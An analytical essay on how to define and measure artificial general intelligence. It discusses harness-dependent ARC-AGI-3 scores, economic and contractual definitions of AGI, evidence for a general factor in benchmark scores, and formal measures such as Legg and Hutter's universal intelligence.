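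### One model, two scores

ARC Prize published scores of 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent for Astra on the day OpenAI launched it in September 2026. Each score came from a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, which used a compact shorthand for positions, rules and planned moves. The Provider Adapter harness used features designed by OpenAI that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories.

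The two headline scores also came from different reasoning settings, but the choice of harness affected the scores more than the amount of reasoning did. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7 on the Standard harness and 98.6 on the Provider Adapter. With the setting at "none", it still scored 96.7 on the Provider Adapter, well above its best result on the Standard harness.

People who play the games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a comparison with people seems fairer on the harness that lets Astra do the same. The Standard harness gives every model the same interface, which makes comparisons between companies fairer. ARC Prize will report results from both, though it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard one.

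Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 with the 7.8 scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used a different harness, Standard. Astra scored 62.7 on that harness, as TNW explained in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* after making the same mistake in its own coverage. The improvement from 7.8 to 62.7 is still large, and it does not depend on which harness best represents the conditions of a human player.

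In a third set-up, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Comparing Astra's learning with a person's therefore requires deciding how much of this software counts as part of Astra.

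On OpenAI's launch page, ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt wrote that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". That claim covers only the benchmark. ARC Prize is not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is open-ended.

### Paid work and profit

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages. If office work took up 40 per cent of a country's working hours, manual work took up the rest, and office work paid three times as much per hour, a machine that could do all the office work and nothing else would cover two thirds of wages but 40 per cent of hours. It is also unclear whether manual work counts at all. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did not mean to include it,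 since the company shut its robotics division in 2021.

If economic value is measured at current prices, the threshold could also move away as machines improve. When machines make a kind of work very cheap, its economic value may fall, and the work that still needs people becomes a larger share of the remaining value. Some forecasters avoid this by fixing a reference year. One version that Aguilera Briones describes requires machines to be able to do more than 90 per cent of the economic roles that existed in 2025, whether or not employers use the machines.

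Morris and colleagues think the charter's threshold is closest to the Exceptional level in DeepMind's scheme, two levels above the one that fits most other definitions. The charter also requires autonomy, which *Levels of AGI* (Morris 2024) rates on a separate scale, from a tool under full human control to an independent agent. A very capable system that people choose to keep under close supervision could therefore count as AGI under DeepMind's scheme but not under OpenAI's charter.

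In their dealings with each other, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used a much simpler test, which was whether an AI can generate $100 billion in profit. Accountants could check that, but profit is a poor guide to intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the iPhone has generated billions without being generally intelligent. A price war could also cut an AI's profit without making it less capable.

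The definition mattered because Microsoft's rights under the contract depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. According to iClarified (2026), an independent panel would have decided whether it had. On 27 February 2026 the companies announced that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but two months later they signed new terms. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Microsoft also keeps its licence to OpenAI's models, now non-exclusive, until 2032. Willison, Directions on Microsoft (2026) and The Decoder all interpret the new terms as removing the AGI clause.

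The companies said that the new terms brought more clarity and predictability. With the clause removed, a large commercial agreement that once depended on deciding what counts as AGI now depends on dates. This does not show that their definition was unworkable, since they may have had other reasons to renegotiate.

### The verdicts on the models of 2025

Nobody has tested any one model against every definition, so the table below covers the language models of 2025 as a group. The last row uses the looser performance standard of Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, who judged the models available at the start of 2026.

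| Definition | Threshold | Evidence | AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | At least the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate GPT-4.5 "Emerging" | No |
| Ten abilities | 100 points | Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5 57 | No |
| Skill acquisition | Learns any human skill as efficiently as a human | Best competition entry scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 | No |
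| Paid work | Better than humans at most economically valuable work | No adequate measurement of labour substitution | Undecided |
| Chen and colleagues | Almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do | Conversation, olympiad medals, doctoral-level problems | Yes |

The three negative verdicts do not show that the definitions measure the same thing, because systems can fail different tests for unrelated reasons. GPT-5 fell short on the ten abilities mainly because of memory, perception and speed, whereas the competition entries failed on unfamiliar puzzles.

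Aguilera Briones made a similar comparison in June 2026. He examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He assembled the claim from arguments common between 2023 and 2025 rather than quoting anyone, and judged it on evidence from 2024 and 2025. A definition that counts superiority on individual tasks can support the claim, if one accepts the choice of tasks. DeepMind's levels, the ten abilities and skill acquisition do not support it. The claim cannot be judged by the economic definition without evidence about replacing workers, and people who reject the search for a single definition decline to judge it.

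Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, sorted them into families, composed the claim and did the scoring, which he says independent evaluators still need to check. The result was also fairly predictable, because the claim was about beating people at particular tasks and was likely to do best under a definition based on that.

His explanation of why the claim sounds convincing is more useful. "A well-educated adult" suggests one person who can read, remember, see and plan, but the evidence comes from separate contests. A sprinter who beats a decathlete over 100 metres has not won the decathlon. Anyone making the claim can still say that winning separate contests is enough, but then the comparison with an educated adult means much less than it seems to.

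### The argument that AGI is already here

Chen and colleagues argue in *Nature* that fairness requires judging language models' general intelligence by the same kind of evidence we use for people. We can't look inside another person's head, so we infer general intelligence from conversation and from the problems the person can solve. They say language models now supply more of this evidence than most people do. Daily Nous quotes several of their answers to objections, along with replies from philosophers and other readers.

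Critics say that language models learn inefficiently, needing far more text than a child hears. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to master the game is as good as one who took a single year. This amounts to rejecting Chollet's definition. Their answer is reasonable as long as the game stays the same. If the rules change, the fast learner will be the better player for a while, and a general intelligence should cope with such changes. The philosopher Elisa Freschi objects that the gap between children and language models is too large to dismiss as a difference in speed. She thinks it suggests that children recognise patterns while language models rely on sheer volume of text.

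Others object that language models don't set their own goals. Chen and colleagues respond by comparing them to the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine answering accurately but only when asked. Will Conner, another participant in the discussion, thinks this is too quick. He finds it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them flexibly, in which case an oracle might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent. The oracle example shows that one can describe a kind of intelligence without autonomy, as Morris and colleagues also do, but it doesn't give OpenAI a reason to remove "highly autonomous" from its charter.

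GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. One reader, David Duffy, compares such gaps to neurological conditions like Korsakoff's syndrome, in which people have great trouble forming new memories, and he doesn't think these deficits show a lack of general intelligence. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the zero as decisive, because most of us would say that such a patient still has general intelligence.

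Whether a machine without that ability can do "almost all" cognitive tasks depends on how one counts tasks. If remembering last week's conversation is one task among thousands, the machine can fail it and still pass easily. But running a project, teaching a class and treating a patient also require remembering last week, and if each of those counts as a task, the machine fails at many of them. Chen and colleagues have a good case if memory is counted as a single task. To show that the machine can also do the tasks that depend on memory, they would need evidence from long jobs, which success in olympiads and examinations doesn't provide.

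### Why the thresholds moved

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call AGI a "constantly moving goalpost". One way to judge the accusation is to check whether anyone had pointed out a test's flaw before a machine passed it.

In Turing's test, a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Morris and colleagues reject the test partly because it shows how easy people are to fool. They cite 1966 work by Joseph Weizenbaum, whose simple chatbot ELIZA impressed people who talked to it. Language models that pass some versions of the test came more than half a century later, so sceptics did not invent the objection to avoid admitting defeat, though it may be convenient for them now.

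Some definitions of AGI have become easier for machines to meet. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Few current definitions include greasing a car or fighting. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Researchers may have good reasons for thinking that intelligence does not require handling objects, but by her account they dropped the requirement because machines could not meet it.

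When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not invent its caution about Astra after seeing the result. But it also expected machines to keep needing more actions than people, and it now says openly that Astra has proved this wrong. The foundation is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves AI. Whether those would raise its standard depends on whether "any skill a human can" includes things only a few people have done, such as founding a new branch of science.

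ARC Prize designed its series of tests to expose the remaining gap between machines and AGI, so it has to replace a test once machines can pass it. This keeps the tests informative, but, as Aguilera Briones points out, a score on one version can't be directly compared with a score on the next. A model's 60 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 may represent more ability than an earlier model's 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, but the difference between the two scores doesn't measure how much intelligence machines gained in between.

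## Whether test scores reveal a single general ability

All the definitions of AGI start with somebody deciding which abilities count. Psychologists instead look for general intelligence by giving many people many tests and checking whether one underlying variable would account for the scores. The English psychologist Charles Spearman did this with schoolchildren in 1904 and found that those who did well in one subject tended to do well in largely unrelated ones. He attributed this to a single general ability, which he called *g*.

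Researchers have since applied the method to language models, and most have found one large factor. This is the best evidence so far for premise 1 of the argument for unlimited intelligence, because the factor was found in test scores rather than assumed in a definition.

### Extracting a factor

A correlation of 1 between two tests means that the scores rise exactly in step, and 0 means that they don't rise or fall together at all. Suppose a thousand adults take four tests, with these invented results:

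| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Shape puzzles | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Shape puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Every correlation is positive, a pattern that psychologists call a positive manifold. They use factor analysis to look for a hidden variable that would produce the whole table. A test's correlation with that variable is called its loading. Here the loadings are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for shape puzzles and 0.5 for digit memory. Multiplying two tests' loadings gives the correlation between them (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for vocabulary and arithmetic), so four numbers reproduce all six correlations, although real data never fit this closely.

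The square of a test's loading is the share of the variance, or spread, in its scores that the factor accounts for. This share averages 43.5 per cent over the four tests. Many AI studies use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the tests that accounts for as much of the total variance as possible. On the same table it gives 57 per cent, because it also includes some of the variance specific to each test. It would give 25 per cent even for four unrelated tests, so these percentages mean little without the method and the number of tests.

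Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, says the first component usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in people's test scores. General factors from separately designed sets of tests correlate with each other at more than 0.95, and *g* predicts education, health and performance at work, so *g*, whatever it is, isn't an artefact of one set of tests.

### Correlations without a common cause

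The factor describes how people differ from one another. If all adults could remember exactly seven digits, scores on a digit test could not correlate with anything, and memory would have no part in *g*, however much thinking depended on it. The factor also doesn't have to be something inside each person. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a pattern in the scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes the pattern. Some well-developed theories accept that the pattern exists but deny that a single capacity causes it.

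In the mutualism model, which the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues published in 2006, abilities start out unrelated and help each other grow. A child with a larger vocabulary gets more out of an arithmetic lesson, for example. Each ability *x* has its own limit *K*, and when growth stops it has reached that limit plus a boost from the other abilities. With two abilities and a boost of strength *m*,

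*x*₁ = *K*₁ + *m x*₂ and *x*₂ = *K*₂ + *m x*₁.

If the two limits are independent and vary equally from person to person, the correlation between the finished abilities is 2*m* / (1 + *m*²). When the boost *m* is one quarter, the correlation is 0.47, even though the model contains no general ability. With more abilities, all the correlations are positive, and factor analysis will extract a *g* from them.

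Kristóf Kovács and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. It starts from the observation that any test needs many mental processes and that different tests share some of them, especially those that control attention. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, had already shown how shared processes produce correlations. If each test score is the sum of ten independent processes and any two tests share four, their scores correlate at 0.4, even if no process is used in every test. On either theory, *g* is like a price index in that it summarizes scores but doesn't cause them.

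### One factor or several in language models

Researchers apply the method to AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. *From Benchmarks to Skills* describes the analogy as mathematical rather than cognitive, since the calculation works regardless of what happens inside the models.

The early results conflicted. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one general factor and a narrower factor for knowledge and literacy. Most later work has found one dominant factor. Examples are *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a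 post by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Spread over three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
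| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

According to the *ADELE technical blog*, results conflict because the studies don't meet the preconditions for factor analysis. One precondition is a set of tests that covers the relevant abilities, and psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people.

Correlations between benchmarks also depend on the range of models tested, just as shoe size correlates with vocabulary in a sample that runs from toddlers to adults. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 when the two belong to different categories, such as mathematics and coding. But it warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such figures, since GPT-2 XL, from 2019, will score below Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, on almost any benchmark.

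### Has the factor weakened?

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, asked whether the factor changed as models changed. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 42 per cent of the cells in his table have a score, so most of his calculations use far fewer models. Eight benchmarks had enough overlap in the models scored, and all 28 correlations among them are positive, with a mean of 0.82. His main set has five benchmarks: MMLU (examination questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Nineteen models had scores on all five, and the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance.

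Part of that is progress over time. Krakauer fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only how far each model stood above or below the line. The first component's share dropped to 77 per cent, and every correlation stayed positive. So the factor reflects more than newer models outscoring older ones, although this adjustment doesn't remove the difference between a cheap model and an expensive one released in the same month.

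He then compared periods and found that, on the five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77 per cent among seven models from the following six months. He attributes the drop to companies specialising through new architectures, tuning for code and tool use. On four benchmarks, without GPQA Diamond, the share fell from 92 to 80 per cent, and then to 64 per cent after September 2024, when "reasoning" models arrived.

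The figure of 64 per cent is very weak evidence because it comes from only four models. Krakauer tested what chance alone could produce by shuffling the scores among the models, which destroys any real correlation. With seven models and four benchmarks, the first component still reached 64 per cent or more about one time in twenty, and chance would produce such figures more often with only four models. He says that this test cannot be applied to the last period and that a second factor remains unconfirmed. The drop from 92 to 77 per cent is better supported, but specialisation may not be the cause. As models approach full marks on an old benchmark, their scores bunch together, which can weaken its correlations with other benchmarks.

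Krakauer also looked for specialisation hidden under the general factor. When he removed the first component, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24, and he concluded that models gain in one ability at the expense of another. But the calculation itself produces a figure like that. The component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remaining scores must sum to roughly zero, and a surplus on one benchmark requires a deficit elsewhere. Five quantities with equal spread that always sum to zero have a mean correlation of exactly −0.25. Despite this constraint, MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, which suggests separate clusters for hard reasoning and for routine execution. However, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond was not stable, and within periods it went from 0.92 to 0.13.

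The shift he calls "The Great Rotation" is also small. Adding the model DeepSeek V3 turned the first component by 6.4 degrees, so the old and new weights have a similarity of 0.994 out of 1. The paper gives better evidence for the rise of a general factor than for its fall. Krakauer would rather study how many dimensions intelligence has than talk about AGI, and he doubts that a general factor stays well defined once models use search engines and code interpreters. He compares testing them without tools to testing a literate person who is forbidden to write.

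### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A plain average of benchmark scores is no use for comparing models over several years, because they take different tests and the old tests become too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by borrowing a method from educational testing, item response theory. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula:

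expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α (the slope) is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39 per cent on WeirdML and 25 per cent on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59 per cent on WeirdML and 72 per cent on ARC-AGI.

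A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that took overlapping sets of tests. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, as it is for degrees Celsius, so a score of 150 does not mean 15 per cent more capability than a score of 130.

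The formula gives each model a single capability number whatever the data look like, so the evidence for one dimension is how closely that number reproduces the scores. Ho and colleagues fitted an earlier version of the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It accounted for an average of 81 per cent of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71 per cent on those with more than 25. That is a good fit for such a simple formula, although it was measured on scores that had been used to make the estimates.

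The prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted at fixing software bugs and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Burnham found a second component of borderline significance, with positive weights for computer use and negative weights for vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models, so he named it "Claudiness".

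People would fit the index much worse than models do. Most adults find the early ARC-AGI puzzles easy but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many language models have shown the opposite pattern. A single score cannot rank an adult both above and below the same model, so finding one factor among models doesn't give us a scale for judging whether a model is "human-level".

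### From one factor to one thing

Rich towns tend to have better libraries, swimming pools and roads than poor ones. Factor analysis of a few hundred towns would extract a "general municipal quality" that predicts the state of the parks fairly well. But the towns have no such quality apart from their money and what they spend it on, and building a new library would not improve the pool.

Burnham raises the same possibility for AI. In his "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In his "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers pay to improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. He takes Claudiness as a little evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional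 at mathematics as a result. He thinks companies' spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, though not conclusive, because such training may still generalise well.

Differences in training budgets could make models' scores on different tests rise and fall together. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks and found a strong general factor that rises steadily with the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis (Kearns, 2026), argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies largely reflects model size. In its sample of 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks, the mean correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns controlled for parameter count.

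A correlation of 0.48 is still substantial, so parameter count does not fully account for the factor. But parameter count is a poor measure of budget because it leaves out how much text a developer used and how carefully the developer chose it. Many models in both samples are also modified copies of a few originals, as Hardy and colleagues point out, and copies inherit strengths and weaknesses together.

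Even a perfect measure of budget wouldn't show whether models have a single general ability, since money might pay for one ability that helps with every task or many that each help with only one. A better test is to train a model on one kind of task and see what else improves. Hardy and colleagues have some indirect evidence. Models tuned to follow instructions did better at following instructions than the general factor would predict, and worse at MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, which they call a possible trade-off. The tuning wasn't randomly assigned, so the tuned models may have differed in other ways.

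The general factor also depends on the choice of benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the strong factor partly as a problem with popular benchmarks, because it suggests that they keep measuring the same thing. A large, stable factor can also miss an ability that every office worker uses daily, such as storing long-term memories. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for this ability in the profile that Hendrycks and colleagues drew up, and a test on which all models score zero can't correlate with any other test.

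A positive correlation between test scores can also disappear when new kinds of machine arrive. Suppose four machines score 20, 40, 60 and 80 in mathematics, and each gets the same score in coding, so the correlation is 1. If we add a specialist that scores 100 in mathematics and 0 in coding, and another with the reverse scores, the correlation across all six machines is −0.43, even though the original four haven't changed.

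### The case for a factor that predicts

A defender of general intelligence can accept nearly all of this and argue that it doesn't matter. Temperature summarises the motion of many molecules, and scientists treat it as real even though no single molecule has a temperature. They accept a quantity when it lets them predict things they have not yet measured. If a model's general factor predicts how well it will do on tasks outside the original set, the factor should be accepted for the same reason, even if its cause is still unknown.

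There is some evidence that a single number can predict how long a task AI models can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in terms of how long it takes people, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues related their single capability number to the logarithm of this horizon, fitting the relationship on about 60 per cent of the models and checking it on the rest. The number accounted for 85 per cent of the variance, compared with a median of 62 per cent for individual benchmarks with enough data.

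This is a real success that a meaningless index would not have achieved. It does not refute Vallor's comparison with phlogiston, because Ho and colleagues compared their number with one benchmark at a time, not with several separate abilities used together. Release dates may also explain part of the result, since both capability and time horizon have risen year by year. A harder test would compare how well the general factor and a profile of separate abilities predict performance on an unfamiliar task, using only models released in the same few months. Burnham suggests looking for an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for, but adds that outsiders don't know what the models saw in training.

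If the factor passed, "general intelligence" would name something that present language models have, whatever the mechanism behind it. Someone could reasonably rely on it to forecast next year's model, which would be built by much the same methods. But Premise 3 requires the factor to hold for machines designed by other machines, which Good expected to work on principles of their own. Temperature, by comparison, is a useful concept partly because it applies even to materials that nobody had made when Thomson defined it.

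## Whether a formal measure can fix what general intelligence is

Suppose system A scores 0.9 on a mathematics test and 0.4 on a negotiation test, while system B scores 0.6 and 0.8. Which system is more intelligent depends on how much each test counts, even if mathematics and negotiation scores usually rise together.

| Weight on mathematics | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
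| 4/7 (about 57%) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

If mathematics has weight *w*, A averages 0.4 + 0.5*w* and B averages 0.8 − 0.2*w*, so A ranks above B only when *w* is greater than 4/7. System C scores 0.95 and 0.85, which beats A and B on both tests, so it comes first at every weight.

Dominance can't rank A against B, however, and it becomes rarer as people add tests. If scores on different tests were independent, one of two evenly matched systems would lead on both of two tests half the time, but on all of ten tests only about once in 500 comparisons. Real scores tend to rise together, so dominance does occur. GPT-5, for example, equalled or beat GPT-4 on all ten abilities of an educated adult. But a single new test on which C does worse than A would end C's dominance over A. A formal measure of general intelligence would have to specify which tasks count, and how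 much, without relying on anyone's preferences.

### Counting every computable task

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is the boldest attempt to define general intelligence with a formal measure. It takes intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The measure covers every environment that a computer could simulate, giving simpler ones more weight.

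In this framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

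The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where the sum runs over all the environments *μ* in a set *E*.

- *E* contains every environment that a computer program can describe, including ones with an element of chance, as long as the total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment *μ*.
- *K*(*μ*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
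- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 30-bit environment has a weight of about one in a billion.

The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next term is 58. People prefer 10 because it follows from a simpler rule, and IQ tests mark it as correct. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, agents that favor simple explanations do well on average.

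The measure gives sensible results for simple programs. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked scores higher. By the same reasoning, a machine that excelled only at designing chips and AI software would score very low, though it might start the feedback loop in the argument for an intelligence explosion.

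Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score. Much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses, so they wonder whether people would do much better than some learning algorithms. Without an estimate of the human score, we can't use the measure to judge whether a machine is superhuman. Nobody can calculate an exact score for anything, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this because they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is exact even though no finite set of tests can prove that a sequence is random.

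They would also count a gigantic look-up table as intelligent if it had a high score, because they care only about how well a system works. Tim Maudlin would reject this conclusion.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and sorting a list takes one word in some languages and a page in others. Defining Kolmogorov complexity therefore requires choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. Switching to another reference machine changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. A few hundred bits hardly matter for a file whose shortest description is a billion bits long, but they matter a great deal for an environment's weight, which halves with each added bit of complexity. Even if the imitation program is only 20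 bits long, the weight can change by a factor of about a million.

Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided the reference machines were simple.

Eight years later, Hutter and the AI researcher Jan Leike proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that nothing guarantees this in general. They consider an agent whose first move is "left" and an environment that gives no reward after that move but the maximum reward for ever after any other. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight and every other computable environment a little. On that machine the agent scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different move scores at least 0.999. This can happen even to AIXI, the theoretical agent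 that gets the highest possible score on the original machine.

With another reference machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. This machine puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally until the agent acts, then stops all rewards permanently.

A defender can fairly object that these reference machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter call them unnatural and hope that their results will guide a search for a natural one. Markus Müller had already tried to find one by weighting machines according to how easily they imitate one another, but he found that the weights he wanted don't exist. One could instead allow only machines that can imitate a chosen machine, and be imitated by it, with short programs, but someone would still have to choose that machine. This rule may not exclude the contrived machines either, because Leike and Hutter's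 limit on the length of one of these programs depends on the length of the favoured behaviour's description, and "do nothing" is a very short description.

Leike and Hutter's examples are worst cases, so they don't show that two ordinary programming languages would rank real AI systems differently. Legg and Hutter may still be right that simple reference machines mostly agree about highly intelligent agents. But nobody has proved this, and for now anyone using their formula has to choose between reference machines instead of between mathematics and negotiation.

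Leike and Hutter prove that dominance can't rank agents if every computable environment counts. If C ever acts differently from A, some computable environment leads up to the point where they differ, then gives reward forever after A's choice and none after C's. C therefore doesn't dominate A, and neither does any other agent. C came first at every weight in the opening example because the list had only two tests. Ranking by dominance therefore still depends on which tests are chosen, even though it needs no weights.

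### Software and what runs it

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) objects to the idea of intelligent software. Software does nothing until hardware interprets it, so he thinks claims about how a superintelligent program would behave have no objective basis. He calls the mistake "computational dualism", after Descartes, who treated mind and body as separate.

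In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) puts the objection in symbols. Success depends on *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)), where *f*₁ is the software, *f*₂ is the hardware that turns it into behaviour, and *f*₃ is the environment, including the people who judge the result. Changing *f*₂ or *f*₃ can turn success into failure while *f*₁ stays the same, so he considers claims about success based on *f*₁ alone pointless.

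GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate his point, because the same model's score depended heavily on the harness. A harness is also software, but it serves as *f*₂ because it affects what the model's output leads to.

Bennett is right about claims that mention only the software. His objection is weaker against claims about a machine in use, because a tester can report the hardware and the harness along with the score. Engineers also work hard to make a program give the same results on different computers, so *f*₂ often affects little besides speed.

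His own proposal treats software, hardware and environment as a single system. One system is more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other completes, and others too. This is a form of dominance for pass-or-fail tasks. The comparison needs no weights, but it leaves two systems unranked whenever each can complete a task the other can't.

### No free lunch

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight. If every possible problem counted equally, no learner would be better than any other. Suppose a learner sees the digits 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and has to predict whether the next one is 0 or 1. If both continuations are equally likely, a rule that continues patterns is right half the time, and so is a rule that breaks them. The same is true whatever the first six digits were. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorems, which generalise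 this idea. Every method does equally well on average across all possible problems, weighted equally, so a method that does better than average on some problems must do worse on others.

The standard reply is that the problems we meet in our world are not drawn uniformly from all possible problems. Most possible problems have no pattern to learn. For example, there are about a million sequences of 20 binary digits but only 1,023 programs shorter than ten bits, so fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a description that short. Our world is much more regular. Seasons repeat, dropped objects fall, and most words mean the same today as they did yesterday. Legg and Hutter answer the theorems similarly, by pointing out that their own weights are not uniform. They leave open whether some other theorem of this kind limits what computable agents can achieve.

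This is a good reply to anyone who uses the theorems to argue that general learning ability is impossible. One learner can be better than another across a huge range of real-world problems. But the world's regularity doesn't determine how much each problem should count. A and B live in the same world, yet A is better at mathematics and B at negotiation.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the limits of brains

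Yann LeCun thinks "AGI" is a misnomer because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized", as he said in a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. He preferred the term "Advanced Machine Intelligence", or AMI. Demis Hassabis replied, as The Decoder reports, by distinguishing general intelligence from universal intelligence, which means performance across all computable environments. He claimed that the human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

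LeCun and three colleagues answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) that people have neither kind of intelligence. People have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and they feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but he plays poorly by computer standards.

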